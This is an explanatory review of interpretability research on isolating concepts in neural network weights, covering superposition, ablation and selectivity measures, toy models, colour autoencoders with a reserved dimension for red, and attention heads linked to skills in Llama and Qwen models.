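# Isolating several distinct concepts within a single neural network's parameters

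## Concepts, regions and what it means to isolate them

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the network does its task well. A large language model has billions of them. The same weights help produce answers about chess, French verbs and viruses, because ordinary training does not set aside separate weights for each subject. Researchers who work on isolation study whether one network can hold several subjects or skills in separate parts, so that someone could find, change or remove one without altering the others.

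People want to isolate concepts for several reasons. A part of the network with a single function is easier to understand. Developers would also like to correct an outdated fact without damaging neighbouring ones, delete private or dangerous material, and control who can use certain knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that vaccine manufacture and biological weapons rely on overlapping knowledge. A developer could train separate models with and without such material for different groups of users, but this costs too much for the largest models. If the virology knowledge were in a removable part, one model could serve every group.

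A *concept* here is anything a network can know or do that one may want to locate or remove, such as a fact, a topic, a skill or a property of the input. A *region* is any chosen part of the network, and its pieces need not be adjacent. *Localisation* means finding the region on which a concept depends, or creating one by training. *Isolation* is stricter and requires that removing a concept's region removes that concept and leaves the others intact.

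### The parts of a language model

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input. Neurons side by side form a layer.

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the start of a *residual stream*, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers alternate with MLP ("multilayer perceptron") blocks. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's.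 An MLP block contains neurons that process each token's vector separately. Heads and blocks "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "write" to it by adding a vector back. At the end, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

The residual stream has limited room for the information that layers write to it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. A network usually represents a *feature*, some property of the input, as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. It can hold more features than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*. One consequence is that some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond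 to several unrelated things.

How finely one can draw a region depends on the units used to define it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

Concepts come to share weights because a training step can change any weight, whatever the subject of the text. For each batch of text, the training program computes the *loss*, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If a batch of chess commentary has gradient g and a batch of recipes has gradient h at the same weights, a step of size η on the chess batch changes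 the weights by −ηg. This changes the loss on the recipes by roughly −η(g·h), where g·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss on the recipes stays approximately the same if g·h is zero and rises if g·h is negative. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) collects these products for all pairs of examples in a matrix and reports that in real language models the off-diagonal entries, which are for pairs of different examples, are not zero, since all examples share the parameters. *Interference* is the error or damage that one concept causes another through these updates or by sharing directions with it.

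Tasks interfere with each other less in larger models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted a new task, comparing two tokens under a hidden ordering, into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The task appeared 100 times in every hundredth batch. In the neurons most involved in the task, they measured the cosine similarity between the task's gradient and the gradient from all the other text. In the model with 20 million parameters it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so unrelated text kept changing the task's weights. With 1 billion parameters it was below 0.0001 on average, with a spread of 0.02. In small artificial networks, the same team observed the full cycle in which a rare task left a trace, common tasks overwrote it, and learning had to start again with the next rare batch. Even in the larger model, near-perpendicular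 gradients for one injected task are far from a separate region for each concept.

### Why a direction does not give a region

A researcher may discover that the residual stream points along a certain direction whenever the text concerns chess. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as holding information and weights as reading, transforming and writing it. The chess direction is a finding about activations, and it does not show which weights do any of these things. Because the stream is a sum, dozens of heads and blocks may each have added a little along that direction, and any later part may read it.

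The model might also make no use of a direction. Researchers often find directions with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a layer's activations to predict a label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe shows only that the information is present at that layer. Finding out whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

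Starting from the weights does not give a unique answer either, because a weight matrix can be split into pieces in many ways. For example, a matrix that passes two numbers, x and y, through unchanged can be split into a piece that carries x and a piece that carries y, or just as exactly into a piece that carries their sum and a piece that carries their difference. Cao and colleagues use activations to choose between such splits. They prefer splits in which each piece affects, or depends on, only a few features. Testing this directly means switching off pieces and features pair by pair. They used 36,864 of each for one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, which makes about 1.36 billion pairs, so they needed a substitute that takes less computation.

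### Ablation

The usual intervention on a region is *ablation*, which means switching it off and seeing what the network does worse without it. Zero ablation sets the region's output or weights to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some reference text.

Replacing a part's output with zero may give it a value that it never produces, and later layers then receive input unlike anything in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm from ablation. It deletes information that the part carried, which is the effect one wants to measure, but it can also "spoof" the later layers with a misleading value. To see how much of the harm was spoofing, they gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, so that the right continuation is "John".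 For every head and block, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median part, this constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation. No constant carries information about the particular sentence, so the extra damage from zero and mean ablation came from the replacement value. Zero ablation is safer where training has already run the network with the region off, as Roland and colleagues do with their removable modules.

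Researchers use ablation to test whether a region is necessary, sufficient or selective for a concept. A region is necessary if the network does markedly worse on the concept without it. Since removing any large part does some harm, Li and Subramani also removed random sets of parts of the same size and type, and counted only the damage beyond what those random removals caused. A region is sufficient if the concept survives when the rest of the network is turned off, which is seldom true of small regions. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found small groups of attention heads on which skills such as arithmetic depend, but a model that kept those heads and lost most of the others performed poorly. Isolation does not require sufficiency, because a removable chess region may well rely on the rest of the network for grammar.

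*Selectivity* is how much an ablation harms its target compared with everything else, and nobody can measure it with one concept alone. Imagine a small model with a loss of 2.0 on chess commentary and 2.0 on recipes. A search has proposed a region for each, and ablating them in turn gives these losses:

| Region ablated | Loss on chess text | Loss on recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess region | 3.6 | 2.1 |
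| Cooking region | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Each region is necessary for its own concept, but only the chess region is close to isolated. Removing it raises the loss on chess by 1.6 and the loss on recipes by 0.1. Removing the cooking region raises the loss on recipes by 1.2, but it also raises the loss on chess by 0.9. Testing each region only on its own concept would not have shown this effect on chess, and both regions would have looked like successes.

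Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) turn such tables into ratios in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. For each row, they calculate selectivity by dividing the effect on the target by the summed effect on the other concepts, which gives 16 for the chess region and about 1.3 for the cooking region. The ratio for each column, which they call independence, measures the degree to which a concept responds only to its own region. Chess scores only 1.8 for independence because removing the cooking region hurts it too. Their own experiments tested features in activations for the voice, tense, sentiment and subject of sentences. Most features correlated with a single concept, but when the team amplified them one at a time, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the combined effect on other concepts was larger than the effect on the target. Amplifying two features together had almost exactly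 the sum of their separate effects, which shows that features can occupy separate spaces and not interact, even though each affects several concepts.

A high loss after ablation also does not show that the concept is completely gone. One standard is a *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch without the concept's data. If a model that never saw chess has a loss of 3.5 on chess text, then a loss of 3.6 after ablation counts as complete removal by this standard. If a reference trained without recipes has a loss of 3.8 on recipes, then a loss of 3.2 after ablation means that much of the model's knowledge of cooking remains outside the region supposed to hold it. A *relearning test* briefly trains the ablated model on the removed concept to see whether it picks the concept up faster than a model that never learned it. Roland and colleagues use 512 passages for this, about half a million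 tokens.

### Shared parts, shared content and a shared core

Three different situations are called overlap. In the simplest, two regions have parts in common. In the strict sense, *overlap* is the share of one concept's region that also belongs to another's. If the chess and cooking regions have 5,000 weights each and 1,000 in common, the overlap is 20%. Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of common parts by the number of parts in either region and gives 0.11 for the same case. Neither number measures how much removing the cooking region would damage chess. The 1,000 common weights might matter only to chess and have been included in the cooking region by mistake, or the damage to chess might come from the cooking region's other 4,000 weights. Ablating the common part and the two remainders separately can show which is the case.

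Concepts can also share content. Virology and vaccine design draw on many of the same facts, so removing those facts harms both, wherever the network stores them, and a better search for the region will not help. Roland and colleagues concede that where an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, clean separation may be impossible by any method. A reference model retrained without virology texts helps to identify such cases. If it is also worse at vaccine design, at least part of the loss in vaccine design after removal comes from the shared subject matter and not from a poorly chosen region.

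Finally, a network uses some of its parts for every concept, for instance to produce grammatical text. Bair and colleagues call some attention heads "universal" because removing them damages many unrelated skills and can make the model repeat itself. Li and Subramani looked for shared parts in the circuits of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. They found 17 heads and blocks, 14 of them whole MLP blocks, that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks they tested, which included addition, logic and school science questions. A search that looks only for necessary parts will wrongly include these shared parts in every concept's region.

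This largely explains their main result. For circuits made of whole heads and blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the search method. For circuits of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. However, the neurons that mattered varied more between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example recurred in at least half of the task's examples, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for heads and blocks. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

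### Finding regions or assigning them

There are two ways to try to isolate concepts. One is to search a trained network for the region on which each concept depends, as Bair and colleagues did. This works on existing models, and the concepts need not be known before training. But the network may contain no separable region, and a search will still return a result. The result also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani used two methods to find the heads and blocks for the same task, and the results had a Jaccard index of 0.23. One of those methods gave a higher index, 0.56, for two different tasks. Joshi and colleagues note that an ablation that suppresses a behaviour shows an effect on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the behaviour has a unique location.

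The other route assigns regions during training. Roland and colleagues add a small module for each restricted topic alongside a core that is always active, and they use the topic of each batch's text to control which parameters it may update. The location is then known from the start, but researchers still have to test how much of the topic ended up there. Someone must also choose the topics and label at least part of the data before training begins, so a concept that wasn't chosen by then has no region.

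## Two small networks in which overlap can be calculated

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so a researcher who ablates a region can measure damage only to the concepts they thought to test. In a very small network trained on artificial data, the researcher chooses the features and can work out what any deletion does to each of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks with too little room for their features and studied how the features came to share it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, gave one concept a fixed place during training and then deleted that concept.

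### How features come to share a layer

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, each of which is the strength of one feature. A matrix W compresses the list into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n. The network then rebuilds the list from the hidden units with the same matrix transposed:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b is a constant for each output. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the vectors for features i and j, so it gives the response of output i when only feature j is on. Diagonal entries are each feature's response to itself, ideally 1, and all other entries are interference, ideally 0.

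A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If there are more than m features, the network has to leave some out or let their directions overlap. The result of training depends on the features' sparsity and importance. *Sparsity* is the probability that a feature is zero in a given input (otherwise its value is random between 0 and 1). *Importance*, written Iᵢ, is the weight on feature i's error in the loss, which sums Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs.

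The smallest case, with two features and one hidden unit, shows why sparsity matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze it in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, for features that are either 0 or 1 and have probability p of being 1. If the hidden unit represents only the first feature and the second output is always zero, the network errs whenever the second feature is on, and the average squared error is p. Alternatively, the two features can share the hidden unit with weights 1 and −1, so that it holds the first minus the second. One output then detects positive values and the other negative ones. This fails only when both features are on and cancel out, so the average error is 2p². Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on 5% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

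The ReLU is essential to this. A purely linear readout of the shared unit captures at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear version of the toy model gains nothing by representing more than m features, and training keeps only the m most important.

Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU version with five features of differing importance and two hidden units. When the features were on most of the time, the two most important had directions at right angles and the other three had none. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five had directions, which formed a pentagon. Changes between such arrangements can be abrupt. When the team took a regular pentagon and made one of its features rarer, the other four first shifted into the space around it. Then the pentagon collapsed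 into two opposite pairs, and the rare feature no longer had a direction.

Overlap also depends on which features occur together. Where there was room, features that tended to be on at the same time had directions at right angles, while features that were never on together tended to have opposing ones. If the same is true of large networks, the concepts that share a direction with chess will be ones that seldom appear in the same text as chess. Testing draughts and card games after removing chess would then miss the damage to those concepts. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

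### Deleting one unit from the pentagon

The pentagon network represents five features as vectors of length 1 in two hidden units, spaced 72 degrees apart, with the first vector along the first unit. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of about 0.31, and vectors two steps apart have one of about −0.81. With zero bias, if only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so in the intact network the only interference visible in the output is the 0.31 on each neighbour.

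A negative bias could remove that interference as well, but it would also make weaker features come out too low. If the vectors had a squared length of 1.45 and every bias were −0.45, a single feature at full strength would produce an output of 1 for itself and 0 for the others, but a feature at strength 0.5 would produce only 0.28. In the trained pentagons, the bias was only slightly negative.

Deleting the first hidden unit leaves each vector with only its second coordinate, so its response to itself becomes the square of that coordinate. The table lists the squared error over all five outputs when each feature is on alone at strength 1.

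| Feature | Vector | Response to itself after deletion | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The deletion removes one concept and damages the other four. Features 3 and 4 are damaged more than their responses of 0.35 suggest. When feature 3 is on, the output for feature 2 is now 0.56, higher than the output for feature 3 itself, so the larger of the two outputs identifies the wrong feature. The deletion scores about 0.6 on the selectivity ratio of Mueller and colleagues, because the error on feature 1 rises by 0.81 and the errors on the other four rise by 1.36 in total.

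Deleting a different direction would not help. For any direction in the plane, the squared components of the five vectors along it add up to 2.5, so deleting it lowers the sum of the five self-responses by 2.5. The target can account for at most 1 of this, so at least 1.5 must come from the other features. No other arrangement of five vectors of length 1 would reduce the total overlap either. For d such vectors in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different vectors, with each pair counted in both orders, sum to at least d(d − m)/m. Shi and colleagues point out that the pentagon meets this bound, which is 7.5 for five vectors in two dimensions.

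With orthogonal storage, each of the two hidden units holds one feature. Deleting the first unit removes its feature and leaves the other feature's response at 1. The two features are perfectly isolated, but the network never learned the other three.

Deleting hidden units can make features look entangled even when their directions are orthogonal. Rotating the two orthogonal directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, so deleting either unit halves both responses. Deleting one feature's direction removes only that feature. A polysemantic unit is therefore not proof of superposition. In the pentagon, however, no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

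One clean way to remove feature 1 from the toy network is to set the two weights in its column of W to zero. The other four features keep their full responses and lose a source of interference. This works because the input has a separate, labelled number for each feature. In large language models, as *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) notes, the input is already in superposition, so no column of weights serves just one feature.

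### What changes in a wider layer

A network with two hidden units is an extreme case. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the case of interest as one with far more features than neurons, but far fewer features active at any moment than neurons. If many unit vectors are spread evenly in m dimensions, the squared dot product of a typical pair is about 1/m, or 0.001 in a layer of 1,000 dimensions.

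Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a variant of the toy model to study how this affects the loss. When nearly all features had a direction, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When only the most frequent features had one, the loss depended on how common the missing features were. They then compared four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature, and found that the loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues accept that this supports an account of the last matrix in those models, which produces the token probabilities, but not that it explains the loss in the rest of the network. Researchers still disagree about how much large models rely on superposition, if at all.

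Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that widening a toy model first lets it represent more features and only later gives each feature more room. They trained models on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were on in each input. In narrow models the features split into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the models were widened, more features gained a direction, and the number of represented features per dimension rose. This ratio peaked around a critical width at which every feature had a direction. Beyond that width, further widening mainly reduced interference, and the loss again fell roughly as 1/m. The critical width is proportional to E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features and n the total, which gives about 265 for this experiment, up to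 a constant factor. When some features were rarer than others, the rare ones gained their directions last. The theory assumes that features are directions and mostly treats them as independent, and the paper does not test other architectures.

The pentagon calculation also applies to wide layers. Suppose 10,000 features are spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. Deleting one feature's direction lowers the sum of all the self-responses by 10. The target loses 1, and the other 9,999 features lose 9 between them, or less than 0.001 each. Ordinary tests would not detect a loss that small. But deleting the directions of 100 features lowers the self-responses of the remaining 9,900 by about 9% on average. A method that seems to isolate one concept perfectly can therefore do substantial harm when it is applied to 100.

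Interference also adds up when many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to recover every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activations needs a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Later layers of a network begin with a linear readout, so the near-k² requirement applies to them if they are to read all of these features directly.

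### Computing with shared neurons

So far the hidden layer has only stored features for later recovery. A layer in a real network also computes new features from old ones, and *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability* says that a layer computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature, which would take two ReLU neurons per feature if no neurons were shared. With sparse inputs, the trained network worked with fewer neurons than features. In one pattern they traced, a neuron excited an unrelated output as a side effect, and a second neuron suppressed that output. Ablating the second neuron would therefore make a feature appear where there was none, and a search for lost abilities would miss this damage.

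Computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them. If only a few features are on at once, a layer of m neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m. But as Shi and colleagues explain, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that the number of outputs a network can compute grows at most about as fast as m²/log m. Their proof applies to networks of fixed depth and precision whose weights can be set to compute any list of outputs, each the logical AND of two inputs.

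A construction by Hänni and colleagues, also from 2024, uses each neuron to help compute the ANDs of many pairs of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, which are 0 or 1, and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on. The readout checks whether two particular inputs are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other inputs sometimes activate the same neurons, but with sparse inputs this is rare enough for the average to be reliable. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues can run logical circuits about m^1.5 wide in a layer of m neurons, while Adler and Shavit come close to m² by thresholding the results after each stage.

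Designs like these prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. An early trained example had 50 neurons and was supposed to compute 100 functions. Later work traced its advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and unintentionally mixed the inputs into the target. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, retrained the network without that connection. It had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, about two of which were on at a time. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed 50 of the functions perfectly and did not compute the other 50. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well, though its outputs were somewhat too small.

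The two authors then found that each function in this network is identified by its particular combination of neurons. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. To check this, they took the activations that one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the one for the second input.

That arrangement is bad for ablation. Switching off a single neuron weakens 10 to 12 functions but eliminates none. Switching off all five or six neurons of one function eliminates it but, at the reported averages, also removes a neuron from as many as 54 of the other 99. The network trained on squared error would have been much easier to take apart, but it could do only half as much.

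Shared directions also create unwanted connections between features. The entries of 0.31 in the pentagon's WᵀW do not help with the task and result only from the lack of space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and say they have come to see them as a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general, not just on single examples.

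### Giving red a dimension of its own

Fraser and Wielopolski instead decided before training where a concept should go. Their networks are autoencoders for colours, and the concept to remove was red. An encoder turns the red, green and blue values of a colour into a vector of four or five numbers, and a decoder turns that vector back into a colour.

Between encoder and decoder, the network divides the vector by its own length, so that every colour lies on a sphere of radius 1. Only the direction of a vector can then carry information, and the dot product of two colours' vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss adds several terms to the squared error of the reconstructed colour:

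- The *separation* term raises the dot product of every pair of colours in a batch to the power 100 and takes the average. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 contributes only 0.00003, so the term pushes apart only colours that almost coincide.
- The *anchor* term is 1 minus the dot product between a colour and a direction fixed in advance, here the first dimension. It applies only to examples with the label "red" and pulls them towards that direction.
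- The *subspace* term, for concepts that need more than one direction, penalises labelled examples for any component outside the dimensions set aside for them.
- The *repulsion* terms reverse the last two. They push every example, labelled or not, out of certain dimensions or away from a certain direction.

Very few training examples needed a label. On average, 83 of the 96,064 had one, with a spread of 8. Pure red received a label 8% of the time, and the probability dropped steeply for less pure reds. But the examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour came up about 188 times and pure red was labelled about 15 times. The concept was only a small cluster of colours, each of which the network saw many times.

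Each experiment used 60 networks trained from different random starting points. The networks were compared on reconstruction loss, on how well the colours followed the intended layout, and on the selectivity of the intervention. The reported network is the most selective of those that no other network beat on all three measures. "Selectivity" here means the R² of a fit that predicts each colour's error after the intervention from its similarity to red.

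They tried two interventions. *Suppression* leaves the weights alone and subtracts the red component from a colour's vector while the network runs. *Weight ablation* permanently sets to zero the encoder weights that produce the first dimension and the decoder weights that use it. The first set of networks had four dimensions and only attracting terms, which anchored red to the first dimension and drew all vivid colours into the plane of the first two. The table shows how much each intervention increased the mean squared error on different colours from its initial value of 0.00.

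| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Ablation, attraction only | Ablation, dimension reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the networks with attraction only, ablating red harmed cyan as much as it harmed red, because the vivid colours had formed a colour wheel with cyan opposite red. Red was at +1 on the first dimension and cyan was near −1. Lime and purple, roughly a quarter of the way round, had almost nothing on that dimension and were not harmed. Deleting the dimension left red and cyan with vectors close to zero, which the network then stretched back to length 1 in an arbitrary direction. If the result is a random colour, the expected error on red is one third, very near the measured 0.33. Suppression spared cyan because its strength depends on how far a colour points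 towards red, and is zero for colours that point away.

Red and cyan had thus become opposite ends of a single axis, like the two features that share one hidden unit in the toy model. Lack of room forced the sharing in the toy model, but not here, since a colour takes only three numbers to describe. The anchor term specified where red should go, but no term kept other colours off the opposite end of the same axis. The plane for vivid colours did not cause the pairing either, since ablating red still raised the error on cyan by 0.25 in networks without that plane.

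To clear the first dimension for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added two repulsion terms, one pushing all colours out of that dimension and one pushing them away from the point opposite red. Both terms also acted on red, so their timing mattered. The repulsion from the dimension was strong at the start, to empty it, and faded to almost nothing by the middle of training, while the anchor term took over and drew red in. They found no constant weights that worked in any of their experiments. With the dimension reserved for red, ablation raised the error on red by 0.34 and on cyan by 0.00.

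The two sets of networks differed in more than the repulsion terms. The second set had a fifth dimension, and two hidden layers of 10 units instead of one of 16. The network reported from the first set was the one in which suppression was most selective, while the network reported from the second was the one in which ablation was most selective. The position of cyan on the axis makes it very likely that reserving the dimension caused most of the difference between 0.34 and 0.00, but the comparison is not like for like. A typical run would also not give 0.00. Over the 60 networks with a reserved dimension, the R² for ablation averaged 0.86 with a spread of 0.15, compared with 0.98 for the reported network.

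The larger gap in the evidence on isolating several concepts is that the authors removed only one concept from each network, in a space of four or five dimensions. In a separate experiment, they confined vivid colours to two dimensions and deleted both. This raised the error on red, lime, cyan and purple by 0.16 to 0.33 and left black, grey and white intact, so a concept can occupy more than one dimension. But they did not anchor two concepts in the same network and delete each in turn to test whether this left the other intact.

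The colour networks also had ample room to reserve one of their five dimensions for red and store everything else in the other four. In the pentagon network, reserving one of the two hidden units for feature 1 would leave one unit for the other four features, and that unit could hold only two of them, as an opposite pair. Reserving a dimension for a feature stores it orthogonally to the others, which uses up space that superposition would have shared among several features.

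Fraser and Wielopolski raise some of these problems themselves. As the number of anchored concepts grows, the attracting and repelling terms may compete and make training difficult, and they do not know at what point this would harm the main task. Placing a whole family of related concepts in one subspace might help, because it needs fewer terms. They also warn that ablation may leave traces that help someone recover the concept. For example, the vectors for red might be unusually short before the network rescales them, which would reveal that something is missing.

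They would like to try transformers about the size of GPT-2 next. Similarity between concepts in language depends on context, and people disagree about labels, so anchoring may take more labelled examples than it did for colours. Their first idea is to label whole passages, using source information or an automatic classifier, and apply a weak anchor term to every token in them. Which layers to constrain is an open question, as is whether the constraint would hold, because the residual stream could carry the same information past an anchored layer.

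## Attention heads for mathematics, code, swearing and rhyme

Fraser and Wielopolski chose where red should go before training began. Bair and colleagues searched language models that were already trained for the parts a skill depends on. They studied four skills in each of six open models, three Llama and three Qwen, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The results can be used to compare several regions of the same network.

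The team searched for attention heads involved in four skills, namely solving mathematical word problems (the GSM8K benchmark), writing short programs (MBPP), swearing and rhyming. Earlier researchers had traced single facts to particular neurons and layers, often in MLP blocks. To measure swearing, the team wrote 12 prompts, such as a parent's question about which words to keep a son from using, and counted the profanities in the answers as a percentage of the intact model's count. They also tracked the model's average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU) as a general measure. The label L16H21 means head 21 in layer 16, with heads and layers numbered from zero.

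### Searching with random sets of heads

The obvious search switches off each head in turn, measures the accuracy, and removes the head whose absence lowers accuracy most. It then repeats the process to find the next head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding five takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. A faster version stops after the first 1,024 evaluations and picks the five heads whose absence lowered accuracy most.

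Bair and colleagues used compressed sensing, a family of techniques for recovering a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the search went as follows:

1. Draw 100 random sets of heads, each containing about 2% of the total, or 20 heads. Balance the sets so that every head appears in about two of them.
2. For each set, replace the output of its heads with zero and measure the model's accuracy on 100 word problems.
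3. Fit a regression that predicts each accuracy as a baseline plus one coefficient for every head that was off.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, switch them all off together, and test the model on the full datasets.

With 100 measurements and 1,024 unknown coefficients, countless solutions fit the data perfectly. The team therefore used Lasso regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero and leaves only those that explain much of the variation.

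This works if only a few heads matter much for a given skill (sparsity) and if removing several heads does about as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone (additivity). The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise. If both assumptions hold, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to k·log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total number of heads. For five important heads among 1,024, this is about 27, up to a constant factor.

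The search took 100 evaluations for mathematics and rhyme and 200 for code and swearing, not counting tuning. It was nearly as effective as the full greedy search for swearing (a loss of 85.4% against 87.5%) and somewhat less so for mathematics (48.4 points against 55.4). For rhyme it found much weaker heads (34.5 points against 59.3). Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of sets and three set sizes. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the shorter greedy search, so the method saves many evaluations only for someone who already knows good settings.

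Additivity is the more doubtful assumption. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, modelled interactions between heads of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about US history. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in deep layers than in early ones. ProxySPEX also chose better heads to prune than Lasso did. Bair and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with their own Lasso search on word problems. ProxySPEX, given 500 evaluations and only three layers to search, found five heads whose removal lowered the score by 41.9 points. Their own search covered the whole model with 300 evaluations and found heads whose removal lowered it by 41.1. Additivity therefore seems good enough for finding the strongest heads for one skill, but it is a weaker basis for predicting the effect of removing the heads for several skills at once.

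### What the model loses with five heads

The table gives the average loss on each skill after removing its five heads, with the loss on the general score in brackets. Losses are in percentage points, except for swearing, which is measured relative to the intact model.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 (1.0) | 11.7 (0.7) | 80.0 (0.5) | 18.3 (2.7) |
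| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 (1.3) | 10.4 (1.0) | 36.0 (1.2) | 20.1 (0.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 (1.0) | 6.9 (1.2) | 73.0 (1.5) | 32.7 (0.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 (0.2) | 36.0 (2.2) | 32.6 (1.4) | 30.1 (2.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 (1.0) | 34.9 (3.7) | 61.2 (0.3) | 27.7 (3.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 (0.7) | 49.0 (1.8) | 21.8 (0.1) | 17.4 (0.6) |

In all 24 cases the score on the target skill fell more than the general score. The skill scores fell by 6.9 to 80.0 points, and the general score never fell by more than 3.7. Only one skill disappeared completely, in Qwen-2.5-14B, which solved 36.0% of the programming problems when intact and none without its five code heads.

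The table gives little support to Bair and colleagues' interpretation that larger models localise skills more strongly. In the smallest Llama model, swearing depends more on five heads than it does in the middle model, and rhyme depends more on five heads than it does in the largest. Among the Qwen models, the largest lost the least in mathematics.

Two checks on Llama-3.1-8B support the mathematics result. Removing five random heads lowered the score on the word problems by about 6 points, with a spread just as large, so most of the 40.6-point drop comes from the choice of heads. Mean ablation of the chosen heads lowered the score by 36.3 points, which suggests that the misleading values produced by zero ablation explain little of the loss.

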